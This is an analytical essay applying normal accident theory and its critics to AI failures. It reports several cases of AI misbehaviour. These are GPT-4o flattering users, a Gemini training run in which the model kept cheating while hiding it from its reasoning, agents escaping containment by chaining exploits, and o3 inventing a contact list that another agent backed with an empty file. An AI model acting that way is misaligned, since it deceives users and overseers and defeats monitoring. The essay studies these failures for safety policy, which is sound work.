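Software has an advantage over refineries here, because researchers can read the dependencies from the code. Perrow (2011), in *Software Failures, Security, and Cyberattacks*, cites work by Alan MacCormack and colleagues on "propagation costs," which measure how far a change in the design of one component affects the others. For a program with $n$ components, one can write this as

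$$\text{propagation cost}=\frac{\text{number of pairs in which a change to the first can reach the second}}{n^2}.$$

The change can reach the second component directly or through others, and each component counts as reaching itself.

Suppose a program has four modules in a chain, so that a change to A can affect B, a change to B can affect C, and a change to C can affect D. A designer then removes the link between B and C, which leaves two separate pairs.

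| Where the change starts | Modules it can reach in the chain | Modules it can reach in the two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B, C, D | A, B |
| B | B, C, D | B |
| C | C, D | C, D |
| D | D | D |
| **Total out of 16** | **10 (62.5%)** | **6 (37.5%)** |

Removing one link lowers the propagation cost from 62.5 to 37.5 percent. Keeping the chain and adding a link from D back to A would instead raise it to 100 percent, because a change to any module could reach every module.

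MacCormack and colleagues compared programs that did similar jobs and found that a change in an open-source program usually stayed within its module, while a change in a proprietary program affected many more components. Perrow attributes this largely to open-source programmers working in different places on separate parts. But a team working in one place can also produce a modular program if it sets out to. When programmers rewrote Mozilla to make it less complex, it became more modular than a Linux system. Engineers chose how much the parts depended on one another, as they did in air traffic control.

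Perrow used these findings to argue that Microsoft's integrated software made American infrastructure vulnerable to attack, though he conceded he couldn't prove it. MacCormack's team couldn't examine Microsoft's operating systems because the company kept the core code private. Perrow also thought the internet as a whole was remarkably robust, partly because its users have millions of different combinations of software and security settings.

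Propagation cost measures how parts depend on one another in the design, but not how fast trouble spreads when the program runs. Suppose two programs have the same dependencies, but modules in one pass on their results within a millisecond, while results in the other wait in a queue until a clerk checks them the next morning. The two have the same propagation cost, but Perrow would call only the first tightly coupled. MacCormack and colleagues use "tightly coupled" for programs whose parts have many dependencies. Leveson and colleagues point out that engineers distinguish these two properties as time coupling and structural coupling.

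Propagation cost also isn't quite a measure of interactive complexity. The chain of four modules scores higher than the two pairs, yet a chain is about as linear as a system can be. Sammarco compares such a system to a line of dominoes, where anyone can see what will fall next. One of his measures counts the independent paths through a diagram, and a simple chain scores 1, the lowest possible.

### Rating AI systems

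Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, rate AI systems on Perrow's two dimensions. The analyst picks something that the AI controls, rates the coupling and complexity around it, and looks up the risk of a system accident in a table:

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| Medium | Low | Medium | High |
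| Low | Low | Low | Medium |

They try this on the Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, HAL-9000, the fictional computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users manipulated into producing hate speech in 2016. They rate the risk from the Roomba's movement around a house as medium. They rate the risk from Tay's tweets as catastrophic because interactions on social networks are highly coupled and complex, even though the worst damage they list is to Microsoft's reputation.

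Williams and Yampolskiy do estimate the possible damage separately, which addresses the objection that Perrow's chart leaves out the hazard. But their estimates are rough. They estimated that a Roomba could do at most a few hundred dollars' worth of damage, but added in a footnote that a similar robot got tangled in the hair of someone sleeping on the floor, and paramedics had to help free the person.

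Analysts rate coupling and complexity by their own judgment. Williams and Yampolskiy call the difference between linear and complex interactions "ultimately subjective," since a process that seems complex to a beginner can become linear with experience. They use only three categories for coupling because finer ones would probably be arbitrary, yet they also describe a scale from 1 to 5. They also count feedback loops as a sign of tight coupling, while Perrow lists them under complexity.

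Two raters could easily disagree about Tay. Williams and Yampolskiy recommend having a person check each tweet before it goes out, so a rater might decide that delay was possible and rate the coupling as medium. They also say that social interactions are more linear for skilled humans, so the same rater might call the complexity moderate. Those two changes lower the risk from catastrophic to medium.

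They did not test whether raters agree, but such a test would be easy to run. Several analysts would rate the same systems independently, and a statistic such as Cohen's kappa would correct for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of systems on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 70 percent of systems and would agree on 40 percent by chance, kappa is 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A low kappa would mean that the result depends on who does the rating, but even a high one wouldn't show that the ratings predict accidents.

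Other items in the scheme need less judgment. Williams and Yampolskiy ask how long an AI's output takes to affect the thing it controls, and how often a person checks on it. For the Roomba, the output takes effect in seconds and the checks are weeks apart. An observer could time both, and they come close to what Perrow meant by tight coupling. Together with a count of dependencies from the design, they would cover much of what he had to judge by eye. Unexpected interactions would still be hard to measure, because whether an interaction is unexpected depends on what the designers and operators know.

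## Does the critique undermine the claim that AI accidents are normal?

Legal scholar Matthijs Maas applied normal accident theory to AI in a short conference paper, *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'* (2018). He told policymakers to treat normal accidents in AI "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability." He did not cite Hopkins, who had first criticized the theory almost twenty years earlier.

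Maas argues in four steps:

1. AI systems are complex and opaque. Many algorithms are black boxes, nobody can formally prove how a neural network will behave, and no test can cover every situation it will meet.
2. They are tightly coupled and fast, especially when they run on large networks or compete with one another, as in high-frequency trading. A person watching may not be able to stop an error in time.
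3. The people who build and run them have goals besides safety. A team near a deadline may not want to report an odd result, and a company may fear that details of an incident will reveal how its system works.
4. Competition makes all this worse. It rewards speed, forces systems to act on messy data, and gives rivals a reason to hack or deceive them. In the extreme case, military systems could set off a "flash war," much as trading algorithms have set off flash crashes.

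He allows two exceptions, neither of which applies on a battlefield. Some AI decisions take effect slowly because people have to carry them out, as when a court uses an algorithm in sentencing, and this leaves time to spot mistakes. In fields such as healthcare and transport, everyone involved wants the system to be safe, so even rivals may share what they learn.

By the end, Maas makes a milder claim than "inevitability," finding it "plausible" that many AI applications are even more susceptible to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation.

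### Are AI systems complex and tightly coupled?

Maas writes that AI systems "meet all of the relevant criteria" for normal accidents, but he measures neither complexity nor coupling. Most of his evidence for complexity is about opacity. That matches two items on Perrow's list, indirect information and limited understanding, but other items concern how the parts connect. Even if nobody understands how an image classifier works, its mistakes can interact with very little if it only sorts holiday photographs into folders.

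Maas also cites estimates that software contains 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code. These estimates show that components fail, but Perrow assumes that about every system, including dams.

Perrow's common-mode connections, in which one component serves several others, would be better evidence. Maas instead uses the term for the difficulty of telling whether an error came from a sensor, the training data or an attacker. But AI systems do seem to share weaknesses. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), cites a test by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. A company that uses one model to check another therefore gets less protection than it might expect.

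AI agents can also combine small flaws on purpose. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped containment by chaining exploits and compromised an outside organization's production systems. Small faults in a nuclear plant line up by chance, but an agent looking for a way out can keep trying combinations until one works, so designers can rely less on each combination being unlikely.

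Opacity also creates a problem for Hopkins, because his management-failure account depends on warnings that somebody could have understood. Maas points out that for some AI systems nobody knows what a near miss would look like. Before Three Mile Island, engineers had the incident at Davis-Besse to learn from. If a model's near misses look just like its ordinary output, managers have no warning to pass on.

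It is harder to show that AI in general is tightly coupled, because coupling depends on how people use the system. The same language model is loosely coupled when it drafts a letter that someone will read tomorrow but tightly coupled when it trades shares. Maas concedes this in the sentencing example.

### Incentives and competition

Hopkins's criticism that organizational causes belong to a different theory applies to much of what Maas says about incentives and competition, because a company that makes something as simple as garden chairs can also discourage bad news near a deadline.

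Two of Maas's points do belong to Perrow's theory. He says operators are torn between automating a system for speed and decentralizing it so people can respond flexibly to errors, which is a version of Perrow's dilemma about central and local control. Competition can also tighten coupling, because a firm or an army that removes a human check reacts faster than a rival that keeps one. The resulting accident would still happen because of tight coupling, even though competition had produced that coupling.

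Maas's exception for fields where everyone wants safety is hard to reconcile with normal accident theory, which is about accidents that happen despite everyone's efforts. If a shared interest in safety is enough to exempt hospital AI, the accidents Maas has in mind must come largely from bad incentives, which is closer to Hopkins's view.

His list of disasters that people have analyzed with the theory has a similar problem. It includes the Challenger space shuttle, which Perrow said was not a system accident. Maas cites Perrow's 1984 book for this, although the shuttle did not explode until 1986.

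### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The longer post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), contains evidence for both Perrow and Hopkins. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each "had looked beneficial individually," but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.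 OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI also used thumbs ratings to test its models. Before a launch, it tries the new version on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, among other measures. If users like flattery, flattery raises the model's score both in training and in the test meant to catch problems. This is a common-mode connection in Perrow's sense, and it may be why the test results were reassuring.

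The effects of the changes may have simply added up, though. Suppose the main reward favors a candid answer over a flattering one by 10 points, and three changes each favor the flattering answer by 4. The candid answer wins by 6 points with one change and by 2 with two, but loses by 2 with all three. Testing each change alone would not reveal the problem, but testing the finished model could.

OpenAI had an easier task than the designers of a nuclear plant, because it chose the combination of changes before launch and only had to test that one. It tested the finished model but had no launch test for sycophancy.

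Hopkins could reasonably call this a management failure. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. It was also researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet built that work into its launch checks. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off." OpenAI weighed their doubts against the good test results and launched anyway, a decision it later described as "the wrong call."

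But the testers' warning was much weaker than the ones before Three Mile Island. The testers did not flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine. The missing test is better evidence for Hopkins, because the company knew about the risk and could have measured it.

The system was not tightly coupled either. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It couldn't undo the conversations people had already had, but it had a working model to go back to. The case therefore has some of the interactive complexity Perrow described, but it lacks the tight coupling his theory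 requires for a system accident.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and promising to block launches over behavior problems even when the numbers look good. These management remedies should catch another sycophantic update. They will help less when a combination of changes produces some other trait that nobody has thought to test for, and OpenAI admits that it "can't predict every issue."

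### Google's misplaced penalty

A mistake at Google looks more like a component failure. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut-taking penalty to a model's written reasoning. The model learned to stop mentioning its shortcuts, which doesn't mean it stopped taking them.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with cheating became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning during training, while signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of cheating that the model did without mentioning it in the reasoning rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before,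 so the penalty is the likely cause.

If the number of cheats rose by the same 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Silent cheats | 11 | 46 |
| **Total** | **100** | **126** |

Someone who counted only the cheats that the model mentioned would think it had improved slightly.

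Engineers applied one penalty in the wrong place, and they could have foreseen how it would do damage. A model that is punished in training for writing about cheating is likely to write about it less. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning. Perrow would probably call it an incident, not an accident, because the run was small and Google did not use it in any production model.

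There is some interactive complexity here too. A model uses its written reasoning to work out an answer, and overseers read the same text for signs of misbehavior, so training pressure on the text can make it less reliable for oversight. This hazard is now known, but the same mistake might have surprised engineers a few years earlier, when they understood less about how training affects written reasoning. Whether an AI failure counts as a system accident can therefore depend on when it happened.

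### Errors passed between AI agents

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work on one task, each passing its results to the next. Reid and colleagues describe "cascading reliability failures," in which one agent makes an error and the next accepts it as valid. They cite Barrak's study of a chain of agents that plan, carry out and criticize work. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

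A cascade like this shows tight coupling without interactive complexity, much like Perrow's dam. The error spreads because nothing delays it between agents, but anyone with a diagram of the chain could predict its path. The remedies that Reid and colleagues recommend are correspondingly ordinary: fixed formats for what agents hand over, checks on intermediate results, and saved checkpoints that operators can return to.

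Other failures among agents are harder to trace. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people in mid-2025. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name. The other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for the list over four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

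The interaction was surprising, since few designers would have predicted that an empty file would be treated as evidence. But the system was loosely coupled, because four days is plenty of time to step in, and the main harm was wasted work. The case suggests that slack is less useful with AI agents than Perrow might have expected, because people noticed the error early and still had trouble correcting it.

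"Diffuse causation", as Reid and colleagues call it, comes closest to a system accident. The harm emerges from many actions that were each reasonable, and investigators have no decisive step to find. Better records can help investigators trace an error down a chain, but with diffuse causation they can only attribute the harm to all the agents together.

### Recent work on AI companies

Recent writing on AI companies mostly explains accidents by how organizations behave. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found that, before the Challenger disaster, engineers and managers gradually came to accept a known fault as normal because earlier flights had survived it. Barkett and colleagues rely on her study to argue that AI companies are at risk of the same drift, because the companies compete to release products, take each uneventful launch as evidence of safety, and largely assess themselves. They consider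 this complementary to Perrow's account of Three Mile Island and also cite Hopkins's 2025 book on the Boeing 737 MAX.

They admit that their evidence is ambiguous, because when an AI company revises its safety policy, its standards may be slipping or it may be learning. They suggest checking whether revisions tend to follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. That would be fairer than looking for ignored warnings after a disaster, because researchers could do it before anything goes wrong.

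*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) is closer to Hopkins's view. It calls it a "common misconception" that disasters such as Bhopal and Three Mile Island are freak accidents caused by unforeseeable interactions, and says that people knew about the risks and did not act. It also cites Perrow for the idea that failure is a "normal" behavior of a system, one that designers would probably have removed if they had foreseen it. Each account can be true of some accidents, but they can't both be true of the same accident.

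One of their AI examples involves a false assumption rather than an ignored warning or a surprising interaction. Developers built a model to find the patients who most needed extra care, and used past spending as a measure of how sick people were. Less is spent on Black patients in the United States for the same conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that their measure would introduce it. This case may be closer to Downer's epistemic accidents than to anything in Perrow or Hopkins.

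Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat organizational failure and competitive deployment as separate routes to disaster, and insist that evidence for one step in a route does not support the others. Maas's argument would be clearer if he had done the same, because proof that AI companies are racing one another would not be evidence that their systems are interactively complex.

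### Do Maas's proposals need accidents to be inevitable?

Hopkins also charged that normal accident theory has very little relevance to policy. Maas does draw proposals from it, though he calls them "largely speculative." Each of the main ones depends on a different assumption:

| Proposal | It helps if |
|---|---|
| More slack, or limits on speed and autonomy | People can use the extra time to stop the trouble |
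| Less opacity | People can recognize trouble once they can see it |
| Varied designs | Systems of the same design tend to fail together |
| Shared incident reports | Future accidents resemble past ones |

None of these assumptions requires accidents to be inevitable. Slack is worth paying for whenever

$$p \times L > C,$$

where $p$ is the chance of an accident, $L$ is the loss that the slack would prevent, and $C$ is its cost. If there is a 10 percent chance of an accident next year, and being able to restore an earlier model would prevent $50 million of harm, it is worth spending up to $5 million on that ability. Hopkins could accept this reasoning without accepting anything Perrow said about inevitability.

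Normal accident theory still helps by suggesting where to apply the proposals for slack and varied designs. A regulator with a limited budget would do better to slow down trading systems than letter-writing assistants. The evidence for varied designs is mixed. Kim's result suggests that using different models won't remove shared errors, and the AI Village had models from several companies when the imaginary list spread among them.

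Sharing incident reports fits Hopkins's account better than Perrow's, because reports are of limited use against freak combinations of failures and are most valuable for preventable accidents that could happen again elsewhere.

Maas's point about secrecy explains why companies may not report incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also found that it is hard to give companies an incentive to disclose incidents, and that incidents come to light too late. Barkett and colleagues recommend anonymous, no-fault reporting of the kind American aviation uses.

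The claim that some accidents are unavoidable matters more for liability and insurance, which Maas mentions only briefly. If victims can recover damages only by proving that someone was negligent, they get nothing when an accident happens even though everyone took proper care. A legislature that expected such accidents might make AI companies pay regardless of fault, or require them to carry insurance. But it would only need to believe that some accidents happen without negligence, a much weaker claim than that every complex, tightly coupled AI system will eventually have one.
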